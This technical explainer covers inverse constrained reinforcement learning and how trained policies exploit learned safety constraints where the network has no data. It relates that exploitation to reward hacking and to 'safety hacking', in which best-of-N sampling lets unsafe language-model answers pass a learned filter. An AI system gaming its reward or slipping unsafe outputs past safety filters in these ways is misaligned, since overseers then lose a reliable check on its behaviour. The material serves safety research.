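# How policies exploit learned constraints outside the demonstrations

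## How a neural network learns constraints from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers safety rules from examples of safe behaviour. It uses recordings of experts at work to train a neural network (an adjustable formula with many parameters, fitted to data) that scores situations and actions on a scale from forbidden to allowed. The field exists because many rules are hard to write down. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human drivers, who choose their speed and their distance from the next car according to the traffic, the weather, the rules of the road and social norms. No one has a formula for these choices, but competent driving is easy to record.

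A second program can then use such a network to learn to do the task as well as possible while keeping to what the network allows. But the experts' demonstrations cover only some situations. Outside them, the network may score a dangerous situation as allowed, and a program that gains by going there will tend to end up there. How this happens depends on details of the training, so we explain the training first, starting with the simpler problem in which someone has written the rules down.

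### Policies, rewards, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the learner is in a state s, such as a robot's position and speed, and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory τ is one complete run, and its total reward r(τ) is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that later ones count less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, J(π).

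A constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Altman set out in a book of 1999, adds a cost c(s, a) for each state-action pair and a budget α. Write J_c(π) for the total cost that a policy incurs on average. The problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ α

The constraint is soft when the budget α is above zero, because some trajectories may have a high cost as long as the average stays within α. If the budget is zero and costs are never negative, the constraint is hard, and the policy must never visit a state-action pair with a positive cost.

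Most solvers turn the constraint into a price. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, train the policy on a penalised reward, r − λc, in which the number λ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier. While the policy trains, the algorithm keeps comparing its expected cost with the budget and adjusts the price by a small step η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − α))

The multiplier λ rises when the policy exceeds its limit and falls when the policy stays under it. The policy changes faster than λ, so it has time to adapt to each value of λ before the next. One could also fix λ by hand, but the right value is hard to guess. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Tessler and colleagues set a limit of 25% on the average torque. A fixed λ of 0.00001 left torque at 40.8%, while a fixed λ of 0.1 cut it to 13.9% but eliminated the reward. The adaptive multiplier reached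 26.7% with a reward of about 1,547, slightly exceeding the limit. In practice, the method meets a limit only approximately. It remains a standard tool, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same scheme.

### The lion on the lower bridge

Now suppose that nobody has written down the cost, but experts still obey it, and the learner sees only their behavior. The inverse problem is to find a cost function under which the best policy would behave as the experts do.

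Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a cartoon. Two bridges lead towards a goal, and the reward depends on how quickly the traveller gets there. The lower bridge is on the shorter route. In the real world a lion occupies it, but the simulator in which the learner trains has no lion, so a policy that simply maximises reward takes the lower bridge and would, outside the simulator, end up eaten. The expert takes the upper bridge and accepts a lower reward. That sacrifice carries the information. An observer who knows the reward, and sees an expert pass up the better route, can conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge without ever finding out what. (The conference's own page lists the paper under Malik, Anwar and colleagues, and later work usually cites it in that order.)

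The argument works only if the reward is known in advance. If both the reward and the constraint were unknown, an expert who takes the upper bridge might be avoiding a lion or might prefer the view, and observing more crossings would not show which. Liu and colleagues say this is why the field generally assumes an observable reward. The known reward also distinguishes this problem from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward rather than a constraint.

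### The fewest constraints that explain the behaviour

To turn the observer's reasoning into arithmetic one needs a model of how experts choose. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed one from earlier work on inferring rewards, the maximum entropy model. Let C be the set of forbidden state-action pairs. The probability that an expert follows trajectory τ is then

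p(τ | C) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z(C) if τ avoids C, and 0 otherwise

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(β r) over all trajectories that avoid C, and β describes how closely the expert optimises. Better trajectories are exponentially more likely, though never certain. Forbidding an attractive trajectory shrinks Z(C) and so makes every remaining trajectory more probable.

Suppose the route over the lower bridge has a reward of 10 and the route over the upper bridge has a reward of 9, with β = 1. If both bridges are open, an expert takes the upper one with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e¹⁰), or about 0.27, and the probability that ten experts all do so is about two in a million. If the lower bridge is forbidden, that probability is 1, so ten such demonstrations strongly favour the constraint. A single expert on the lower bridge would reduce the constraint's likelihood to zero, which is why Scobee and Sastry require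 demonstrations without violations.

However, Scobee and Sastry point out that if every possible set of state-action pairs is a candidate constraint, maximum likelihood alone always forbids everything the experts did not do. To avoid this, they use the minimal-constraint principle, which is to choose the fewest constraints that explain the demonstrations. Their algorithm starts with no constraints, and each candidate forbids a single state, action or feature of the environment. In each round, the algorithm adds the candidate that rules out behaviour with the highest total probability without ruling out any demonstration. It stops when the next addition would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

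Suppose the example also includes a distant ford with a reward of only 2. Once the lower bridge is forbidden, the probability that all ten experts take the upper bridge is already about 0.991. Forbidding the ford as well would raise this to 1, which is too small a gain to justify another constraint, so the ford stays open even if a second lion is waiting there.

In a test on a nine-by-nine grid, the algorithm recovered constraints from 100 demonstrations that matched true ones, but it missed a forbidden diagonal move, up and to the left, which travellers heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely have chosen anyway. Lowering the threshold adds constraints, including false ones, particularly when there are few demonstrations. Given recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three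 free ones.

### The constraint network and its gradient

The search of Scobee and Sastry works only where one can list the states and actions one by one, and it needs to know how the environment responds to each action. Neither holds for a robot with dozens of continuous joint angles and speeds. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a constraint network ζ, which takes a state-action pair and returns a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Other papers call it a feasibility function and write φ. The learned cost is

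ĉ(s, a) = 1 − ζ(s, a)

and it stands in for the true cost c, which the learner never sees. The score of a whole trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps, so one step near 0 pulls the entire trajectory near 0.

Put ζ(τ) where the model above had a strict yes or no, and the average log-likelihood of N demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N becomes

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [β r(τᵢ) + log ζ(τᵢ)] − log ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) dτ

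where θ stands for the network's parameters. The first part grows when the network gives the demonstrations high scores. The integral is the old Z, and it grows with every rewarding trajectory that the network allows. Training thus pulls in two directions, towards allowing what experts did and towards forbidding the tempting things they left undone.

Nobody can compute that integral for a robot, but its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters, has a convenient form. Since ∇ζ equals ζ ∇log ζ, differentiating the logarithm of the integral gives an average of ∇log ζ(τ) in which each trajectory has the weight exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) divided by the integral. Under the maximum entropy model this weight is the probability that a policy obeying the current network would follow τ. One can therefore estimate the average by training such a policy and watching where it goes:

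∇L(θ) ≈ (average of ∇log ζ over the expert trajectories) − (average of ∇log ζ over the learner's own trajectories)

A step along this gradient raises scores where the experts went and lowers them where the learner went. Both visited the start and the goal, so the two terms roughly cancel there. The score rises on the upper bridge, which only the experts crossed, and falls on the lower bridge, which only the learner crossed. Once the learner behaves like the experts, the averages match and training settles.

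The reward no longer appears in this formula. It affects the network only through the learner, which goes where reward is high and so determines where the network gets any evidence that something is prohibited.

### The regulariser

A flexible network with few demonstrations will overfit, which here means forbidding too much. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a further term to the objective:

R(θ) = −δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|

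The sum runs over the demonstrations and the learner's sampled trajectories, and δ is a constant, set to 0.5 or 0.6 in the experiments. The term is largest when every score is 1, so state-action pairs are permitted by default, and a pair keeps a high score unless forbidding it improves the likelihood by more than it reduces the term. This extends the minimal-constraint principle to continuous states, with δ replacing the stopping threshold.

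### The policy step and the alternation

With ζ held fixed, the learner solves the usual constrained problem, with the learned cost in place of the true one. It maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus for randomness in the policy, weighted by 1/β, while keeping the expected learned cost within α. It does this using the Lagrange multiplier method of Tessler and colleagues, combined with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm for training policies.

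Anwar and colleagues focus on hard constraints because safety rules and physical limits are often of that type. A hard constraint requires a budget of zero, but the network's last operation keeps its output strictly between 0 and 1. Every trajectory therefore has some learned cost, and no policy could meet a budget of zero. Anwar and colleagues instead describe the budget, α, as very small, which makes the constraint slightly soft for the learner even though it was absolute for the experts. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same practice in the field, with a threshold set slightly above zero.

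How soft the constraint is depends on how one calculates a trajectory's cost from its steps. Liu and colleagues describe one version, in which the cost is 1 minus the product of the step scores. If a thousand steps each score 0.999, the product is about 0.37 and the cost is about 0.63, even though no single step looks suspicious. A discounted sum of step costs is softer, since the policy can make up for one bad step by behaving well afterwards.

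The settings reported for the experiments do not quite match those in the derivation. The paper lists the budget as 0.0, which may be rounded, and the weight of the entropy bonus as zero. Without that bonus, the learner's trajectories only approximate the distribution that the gradient formula assumes.

The algorithm trains a policy against the current ζ, samples trajectories from that policy, updates ζ with the gradient and the regulariser, and repeats. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process on a grid. In the first round, the learner heads straight for the goal, and the network forbids a region on that path that the expert did not visit. The next policy goes around that region, the network forbids part of the new path, and so on until the learner's route matches the expert's.

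Training a new policy for every small change to the network would take too long, so Anwar and colleagues update ζ up to ten times on trajectories from the same policy. They correct for the mismatch by weighting each step with the ratio of its new score to its old one. They stop the updates early if the old and new policies would differ too much, as judged by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. On HalfCheetah, training got worse when they removed either the weighting or the early stopping.

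The experiments used three simulated tasks. In the first, a vehicle is meant to drive laps around a track and earns a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a marked tile. Without constraints, it moves back and forth on one tile and earns more than the expert, who drives laps. The other two tasks used HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant. Both robots are rewarded for distance and move more easily backwards than forwards, but the true constraint forbids them to go back beyond a certain line. The network learned from one demonstration on the track, ten for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant. In all three tasks, the learner matched the expert's reward. A simple classifier, trained to tell expert trajectories from the learner's, did much worse as a source of constraints. A variant of an established imitation method did as well as the network, and fell behind only when the learned constraints were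 reused on other robots.

These conditions are favourable because, in each task, the reward draws an unconstrained learner to the forbidden behaviour. The learner therefore runs into it early, which gives the network its evidence. The maximum entropy formula is also exact only when each action has a single certain outcome, a limit the paper acknowledges.

### Where the network has data

The two averages in the gradient come from two bodies of data. The demonstration support is the set of states and actions that the expert demonstrations cover. The training coverage is the demonstration support plus all the states and actions that the learner's own policies visited while the constraint network was training.

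In the example of the two bridges, the experts take the upper bridge, and the states they visit make up the demonstration support. Over all the rounds of training, the learner also crosses the lower bridge and, once that bridge has a low score, tries detours. The training coverage includes every state visited by the experts or the learner. Neither visits the ford, so it lies outside this coverage. The network still returns a score for the ford, since it returns a number for any input, but no training sample from the ford ever raised or lowered that score.

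Researchers are not always careful with this distinction. Liu and colleagues at one point describe "safe" as within the support of the expert data. Taken literally, that would forbid both the ford and the lower bridge, whereas the minimal-constraint principle forbids only the bridge.

Uncertainty about a score can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, as when nobody has tried the ford. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, as when even a careful walker sometimes slips on an icy bridge. More data can reduce only the epistemic kind. The survey by Liu and colleagues associates epistemic uncertainty especially with state-action pairs outside the training data, which in their account includes the learner's own trajectories as well as the experts'.

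Most later methods derive from the 2021 algorithm, keeping its alternation and changing one of its parts. Liu and colleagues learn a distribution over constraints instead of a single network, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues let the user specify a required level of confidence, and *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu) models the uncertainties during training. The newest work departs further from the 2021 algorithm. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) replaces the learner's risky exploration with higher-reward trajectories simulated by a model fitted to the demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) includes an assessment of safety in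 the estimates of future reward that guide the policy.

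## What it means for a policy to exploit a learned constraint

In the example of the two bridges, the network never learned about the lion at the ford. This did no harm, because the ford route was worth only 2, too little for a policy to choose it. Suppose that training has ended, the network no longer changes, and someone moves the goal downstream, so that the ford route is worth 12 and the upper bridge 7. The network still scores the ford as allowed, because no sample ever lowered its score, so a policy trained on the new reward crosses at the ford and meets the lion.

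That policy exploits the learned constraint. Policies also break safety rules through bad luck or unfinished training. Those failures need different fixes, so a useful definition has to distinguish them from exploitation.

### Four conditions

Let J_safe be the highest expected reward of any policy whose true cost stays within the budget α. Let J_D(π) be the part of policy π's true cost that comes from state-action pairs inside the training coverage D. Then π exploits the learned constraint if all of the following hold:

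- J_ĉ(π) ≤ α: the learned cost is within budget.
- J_c(π) > α: the true cost is over budget.
- J(π) > J_safe: the policy earns more than any truly safe policy could.
- J_D(π) ≤ α: the true cost from inside the training coverage would not break the budget on its own, so the violation depends on places where the network had little or no data.

Neither the experts nor the learner had ever been to the ford, where the learned cost is close to 0 but the true cost is 1. The policy earns a reward of 12, compared with 7 for the best safe policy. The training algorithm raises reward wherever the learned cost permits, so "exploit" does not imply intention here.

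The definition requires the learned cost to be within budget in order to exclude failures of the solver. If a policy's learned cost exceeds the budget, the learned constraint already rules out the behaviour, and the training algorithm has failed to prevent it.

A policy may find a safe route that no expert used and earn more reward than the experts by taking it. This does not count as exploitation, because the policy does not violate the true constraint.

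The reward requirement excludes violations that bring no gain. Suppose that in the original task the network wrongly forbids both bridges. The policy then takes the ford for a reward of 2, although the upper bridge would have given 9. The lion still eats the traveller, but the policy took the ford because the bridges were forbidden, not because of the reward there. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, similarly distinguishes optimisation, which searches for the candidates with the most favourable predictions, from merely meeting an unfamiliar state. The requirement is strict, because a half-trained policy can gain reward from a violation and still earn less than J_safe. A looser version would compare the policy with what the same training would have produced under the true cost.

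The coverage requirement excludes hazards that the network misjudged despite having data on them. In a continuous space, no policy visits exactly the same state twice, so coverage must be defined as being close to enough samples, and someone must choose how close and how many.

Researchers can check this only in simulations where they wrote the true cost themselves. Elsewhere they know neither c nor J_safe, so they often compare the policy's reward with the experts', which is an imperfect substitute.

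### Hard cases

The first case is a violation caused by noise. Suppose a careful walker slips on an icy bridge once in a hundred crossings, each slip costs 1, and the budget is 0.02. The expected true cost is 0.01, so the policy is truly safe, although 50 test runs have a 39% chance of including at least one slip. A few bad runs are therefore weak evidence of exploitation. The policy counts as safe because the budget limits the average cost. Wang and colleagues contrast such a budget with a rule for each trajectory, which a single slip would break. The walker would also exceed an average budget of zero. If every route carries some risk of slipping, no policy can meet a zero budget and J_safe does not exist, so the definition needs a budget that at least one policy can meet.

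Violations can also occur because the multiplier λ has not converged. λ takes time to rise, so an early policy may cross a bridge that the learned constraint clearly forbids. Even a finished run can slightly exceed its limit, as Tessler and colleagues' did on HalfCheetah. Such a policy does not exploit the constraint, because it is over the learned budget. Before attributing a violation to the network, one can rerun the final policy and compare its total learned cost with α.

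The network can also misjudge a hazard inside its training coverage. Suppose the learner has crossed the lower bridge thousands of times, but a strong regulariser holds the bridge's score at 0.995. With a budget of 0.01, the policy can cross, collect the extra reward and meet the first lion. This case meets every part of the definition except the coverage requirement. The result for the traveller is the same, but the repair is different, because a detector of unfamiliar states would not flag the familiar lower bridge. Wang and colleagues use a comparable rule for attributing failures, assigning each one to the earliest stage that went wrong. Missing data counts as a data failure, while an error despite adequate data belongs to a later stage. They add that the final collision alone is not enough to identify which stage went wrong first.

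A learned constraint may also rule out a shortcut that is actually safe. A policy that avoids the shortcut loses reward, and one that takes it exceeds the learned budget but not the true one. Neither policy exploits the constraint, which is too strict (over-constraint). Such a constraint can be very poor even when policies trained on it commit no violations. Anwar and colleagues found a clear instance when they reused constraints from the four-legged Ant on two other robots, a simple Point robot rewarded for circling and an Ant with two disabled legs. The constraints from their two comparison methods, the classifier and the adapted imitation method, led to no violations. But policies trained on them earned less than a policy trained with no constraint, even though the test ended each run at the first violation.

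### LapGridWorld

LapGridWorld, a track task from Anwar and colleagues, is harder to classify. They modelled it on an earlier boat-race environment to test whether a learned constraint can prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. A policy trained without constraints hacks the reward by repeatedly moving on and off one tile instead of driving clockwise laps.

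That policy exploits the reward rather than a learned constraint, because it was trained without one. Once the constraint network is in use, it has to correct for the difference between the written reward and the intended one. The network succeeds in the experiment because the learner shuttles early in training, so the network's training data includes that behavior.

Suppose that a longer shuttle, several tiles forward and several back, also earns more reward than driving laps, and that the learner never tried it while the network was training. A later policy might find it. That policy exploits the learned constraint if the true rule forbids every anticlockwise move. If the true rule forbids only an immediate return to the tile just left, the longer shuttle doesn't break it. The shuttle would still be reward hacking, but even a perfectly learned constraint would not prevent it.

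### Is it reward hacking of the combined objective?

The solver trains the policy on r − λĉ, so when λ is fixed, exploiting a learned constraint is largely reward hacking of this combined objective. Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in 2022 as a relation between two reward functions, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their definition. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

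After the goal has moved, the learned cost is about 0 on both the ford and the upper bridge, so r − λĉ gives 12 for the ford and 7 for the bridge, whatever the value of λ. With the true cost, the ford is worth 12 − λ, which is below 7 once λ exceeds 5. The two objectives then rank the routes in opposite orders, and choosing the ford is reward hacking. If λ is below 5, the policy would choose the ford even with the true cost, and the problem is that λ is too low.

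Reward hacking of r − λĉ is a broader category than exploitation of a learned constraint. A network that forbids a safe shortcut or assigns the wrong cost to a well-known hazard also reverses a ranking, but neither error counts as exploitation.

An adapting λ complicates the claim because the objective then changes during training. The update to λ depends on the learned cost minus the budget, J_ĉ(π) − α, not on the true cost. When the policy moves to the ford, its learned cost is within budget, so λ falls. Raising λ by hand would not help if the ford's learned cost is zero, because the penalty would still be zero. If the network instead gives the safe bridge a learned cost of 0.05 and the ford 0.01, raising λ makes matters worse, since each unit adds 0.04 to the ford's advantage.

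What an adapting multiplier does correct is the scale of a cost, as a simplification by Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes clear. They start from a formulation by Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, which treats constraint learning as a game:

max over c, max over λ > 0, min over π of [J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)]

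Here π_E is the experts' policy and J(π, f) is the expected total of f under π. For a given cost and price, the inner step finds the policy that outperforms the experts by the largest margin. The outer steps choose the cost and price that make this margin as small as possible.

Hugessen and colleagues prove that λ is redundant if the set of possible cost functions is a convex cone. Any non-negative multiple of a possible cost is then also possible, so the cost player can choose λc directly. They also prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning solves the constraint problem if the set of policies is compact and rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same fixed features. This method learns a corrected reward, and the penalty is the difference between the corrected and known rewards.

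Anwar and colleagues use a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, which does not meet the condition, since doubling a cost of 0.9 gives 1.8, outside that range. Hugessen and colleagues therefore tried two other outputs. One is linear and clipped to a fixed positive range, which technically still breaks the condition. The other is nearly unbounded, with a penalty on costs assigned to expert behaviour. They tested both on five simulated robots from the benchmark of Liu and colleagues. The fullest version of their method collected more reward before the first violation than the benchmark's implementation of the 2021 algorithm, and generally violated the constraints less often. Results varied widely between runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to train the policy, so Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that the simpler approach is always better.

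The multiplier also matters when someone reuses the constraint in a new task. Suppose a penalty of 1.5 was enough to keep the policy off the lower bridge when that route was worth 10 and the upper bridge 9. In the new task, the lower bridge is worth 20 and the upper one still 9. With the same fixed penalty, the lower bridge is worth 18.5, so the policy crosses it. If the same function serves as a cost with a new multiplier, λ rises past about 7.3 and the policy returns to the upper bridge. Hugessen and colleagues say that a new task requires such rescaling. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a matching theoretical result in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Learning a reward correction takes fewer samples than learning a constraint, but the correction may fail to keep a policy safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint mitigates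 this problem.

An adapting multiplier thus protects against a penalty that is present but too small. At the ford there is no penalty to enlarge.

### How the risk grows with the number of samples

Many systems built on language models apply a learned constraint when they answer. They sample N candidate answers, discard those that a learned safety filter rejects, and return the remaining one that a learned reward model scores highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines safety hacking as selecting an answer that passes the filter but is unsafe. This corresponds to the first two conditions above, except that each answer must meet a threshold, instead of the average staying within a budget. The definition does not require a gain over every safe answer or a lack of data.

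The analysis assumes that the N candidates are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Let S(t) be the probability that a single candidate passes the filter, scores above t and is truly safe, and let U(t) be the same probability for unsafe candidates. For every t, the probability of safety hacking is at least

(1 − S(t))ᴺ − (1 − S(t) − U(t))ᴺ

This is the probability that no accepted safe candidate scores above t and at least one accepted unsafe candidate does. By a symmetric argument, the probability of safety hacking is at most 1 − (1 − U(s))ᴺ + (1 − S(s) − U(s))ᴺ for every s. If 1% of all candidates are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe candidate, the lower bound is about 0.63 for 100 samples and 0.99 for 500.

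Wachi and colleagues also prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows if the threshold t can be raised along with N so that the expected number of safe candidates above it, N·S(t), goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, N·U(t), grows without bound. High average accuracy does not prevent safety hacking. In a two-answer example where the unsafe answer has probability ε, the typical errors of the filter and the reward model are both proportional to √ε, yet safety hacking occurs with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If one answer in a thousand is unsafe, this probability reaches 95% at about 3,000 samples.

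The effect also appears in a simulation where 39% of candidates are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The reward model's errors are five times as spread out for the accepted unsafe candidates as for the safe ones. The rate of safety hacking rises from 0.023 with one sample to 0.9996 with 8,192, and the average true reward falls from about 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among accepted candidates keeps the rate near its starting value. When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the same spread of errors, the rate fell to zero by 32 samples. More sampling therefore increases safety hacking only when unsafe candidates are more likely than safe ones to get the highest scores.

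The experiment with real language models showed a smaller effect. The team drew 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and ranked them with the reward model Beaver. A separate classifier judged which answers were unsafe. The rate of unsafe top-ranked answers rose from 9.1% with one sample per prompt to 13.4% with 256. Cases in which only unsafe answers passed the filter became rarer, so the rise came from unsafe answers outscoring safe ones. When Skywork replaced Beaver as the reward model, with the same answers and filter, the rate fell to 6.8%. The classifier is also imperfect, so these figures measure disagreement between two safety models.

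Making the selection favour high scores less strongly can limit the growth. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter. Let C measure how far the final selection concentrates on a few of the passing answers, with C = 1 meaning that it leaves their original proportions unchanged. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking differs from κ by at most √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)), whatever the number of samples. If κ is 1% and C is 2, the probability cannot exceed about 11%. Their sampling method keeps C bounded, and in the simulation the rate of safety hacking never exceeded 2.4% at the standard setting. The method cannot remove the unsafe answers that the filter accepted, and with Skywork it did worse than taking the top score, at 8.7% against 6.8%.

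Much of this carries over to learned constraints if one samples whole trajectories from a fixed policy, keeps those with ζ(τ) ≥ 1 − α and picks the most rewarding. Wachi and colleagues note that their framework covers trajectories chosen in this way. The chosen trajectory can be unsafe even if the reward is correct. In a deterministic environment with a hard constraint, no safe trajectory earns more than J_safe, but an exploiting one does. If the fixed policy can produce an exploiting trajectory that is accepted, then with enough samples the chosen trajectory will almost certainly be unsafe.

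The theorems on sampling do not cover ordinary policy training, because each update changes the distribution of the next trajectories. Wachi and colleagues suggest that this adaptive search may amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they neither prove nor measure this. The bound involving C holds regardless of how the final policy was obtained, but it requires every trajectory to pass the filter. Meeting an expected-cost budget guarantees this only on average.

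### Why an imperfect model almost always reverses some ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concerns policies trained inside a learned model of the environment's dynamics. The reward is correct, but the model's transition probabilities may be wrong. The paper defines two transition models as exploitable if there are two policies such that the first has the higher value under one model and the second has the higher value under the other. The setting has finitely many states, all of them reachable, a finite number of actions (at least two), and a discount factor γ below 1.

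The main theorem covers any two ways of assigning values to policies in this setting, whether they differ in their dynamics or their rewards. Unless one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically, a reversed pair exists in any policy set that contains some policy together with all slight variations of its action probabilities. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises one value and lowers the other, small steps in that direction and its opposite give a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the region, the two values rise and fall together there. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies, so the rankings are identical, which the theorem excludes.

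The result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, so considering only good policies does not avoid the problem. It holds for the set of nearly deterministic policies as well.

For finite policy sets, Skalse and colleagues showed that a reward function always has an imperfect but unhackable substitute. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from that result, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Transition models have no such guarantee. In a counterexample with two states and three policies, one policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0, and the third always earns an amount in between. Every transition model therefore ranks the policies the same way, so no two models can differ in ranking and still be unexploitable. Which finite policy sets do allow such a pair is an open question.

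Since tiny reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a tolerance. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε in each direction. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-state probabilities for any state-action pair. No ε-exploitation can occur if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

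H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to 101. The bound is tight, meaning some pairs of models become ε-exploitable as soon as the horizon exceeds it. The paper is theoretical, and its only numerical examples use a three-state environment.

A constraint network makes errors about costs, so the theorem's result about rewards applies directly. For a fixed λ, r − λĉ and r − λc are two reward functions in the same environment. Unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The guarantee for finite sets of policies also applies. With twenty ready-made controllers to choose from, an imperfect penalised reward that reverses no pair can exist, but training is not guaranteed to find it. The paper also proves that every exploitable pair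 of transition models yields a hackable pair of rewards but that the converse fails, so a cost error cannot always be recast as an error in dynamics. Its results about transition models apply only when a method also learns the dynamics, as Zhang, Chou and Chiu's does.

Even the result about rewards does not show that policies inevitably exploit learned constraints. Whether a policy stays within a budget depends on the size of its cost, which a ranking does not determine. If the learned cost is half the true cost everywhere, it ranks all policies correctly by safety, but a budget of 0.1 on the learned cost allows true costs of up to 0.2. Conversely, two policies with true costs of 0.02 and 0.03 may swap places under the learned cost while both stay well within budget. The theorem also does not establish how large a reversal is, whether training will find it, or whether it lies outside the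 training coverage.

A simpler bound applies to cost errors, which the safe-horizon formula does not cover. If the learned cost is never wrong by more than e, a policy's discounted total costs under the learned and true cost functions differ by at most e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.001 and an effective horizon of 100 steps, the bound is 0.1. However, e is the largest error over all state-action pairs, including those nobody visited. The error at the ford is about 1, which makes the bound about the highest possible total cost, so it guarantees nothing.

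### Underestimated costs and missing rules

The definition compares the learned cost with the true cost, which is the cost under the constraint the experts obeyed. That constraint may also leave out a danger. Wang and colleagues separate these two failures in planning systems. In a specification error, the planner's reward, cost or constraint omits the hazard, so even perfect predictions would not help. In cost underestimation, the specification includes the hazard, but the model predicts too low a cost for it. The experiments they review measure violations of costs that researchers had specified, so they do not show that those costs covered every danger.

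Nobody writes a specification for a learned constraint, so the experts' rule serves as one. If the experts know about the second lion and would refuse to cross the ford at any reward, the true cost there is 1 and the network underestimates it. If they have never heard of that lion and avoid the ford only because it is slow, their rule does not forbid crossing, and the true cost is 0. A policy that crosses is in equal danger in both cases, but it exploits the learned constraint only in the first. In the second, even a network that reproduced the experts' rule perfectly would allow the crossing, so someone who knows about the lion would have to supply the missing rule.

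A network also cannot learn a rule that depends on information missing from its inputs. To reuse the Ant's constraint on the Point robot, Anwar and colleagues trained a network that received only the robot's x and y position, since the two robots share little else. Those inputs were enough for a rule about position. If the experts had also obeyed a rule about the angles of the Ant's legs, that rule would have been part of the true cost, but this network could not have represented it, however many demonstrations it had.

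## Why the learned cost can be too low outside the demonstrations

In the two-bridges example, the learned cost at the ford was close to 0, but the true cost was 1. Training can leave this error uncorrected because it adjusts the learned cost only where it has samples. A built-in preference for allowing things and a budget slightly above zero make the error easier for a policy to exploit.

### Scores without samples

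The gradient that trains the constraint network compares the experts' trajectories with the learner's, so a state-action pair that appears in neither contributes nothing to the gradient. Anwar and colleagues weight old trajectories to reuse them, but the weights only change how much a sampled step counts and cannot add a step that no policy took.

A neural network uses the same parameters for every input, so adjusting the score of one state-action pair also changes the scores of others, whereas a table with one entry per pair would leave the entries for unvisited pairs unchanged. The network's score for an unvisited pair is therefore an extrapolation that depends on which visited pairs the network treats as similar.

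For the running robot HalfCheetah, Anwar and colleagues used a network with 20 hidden units, which takes 18 numbers for the state and 6 for the action. Each unit applies tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, so scores far from the data tend to level off. This helps with the rule in that experiment, which forbids every position behind a certain line, because a robot much farther back is likely to get a low score too. But if the rule also forbade positions farther forward than any run had gone, the network would probably score those positions as allowed, because all the samples near them were allowed.

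More demonstrations help less than one might hope when there are many inputs. The four-legged Ant has 113 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions, and its 45 demonstrations of 500 steps supply 22,500 points. Splitting each dimension into a low half and a high half gives about 10³⁶ cells. The robot can reach only a small share of these cells, but the learned cost must still extrapolate to most combinations of states and actions.

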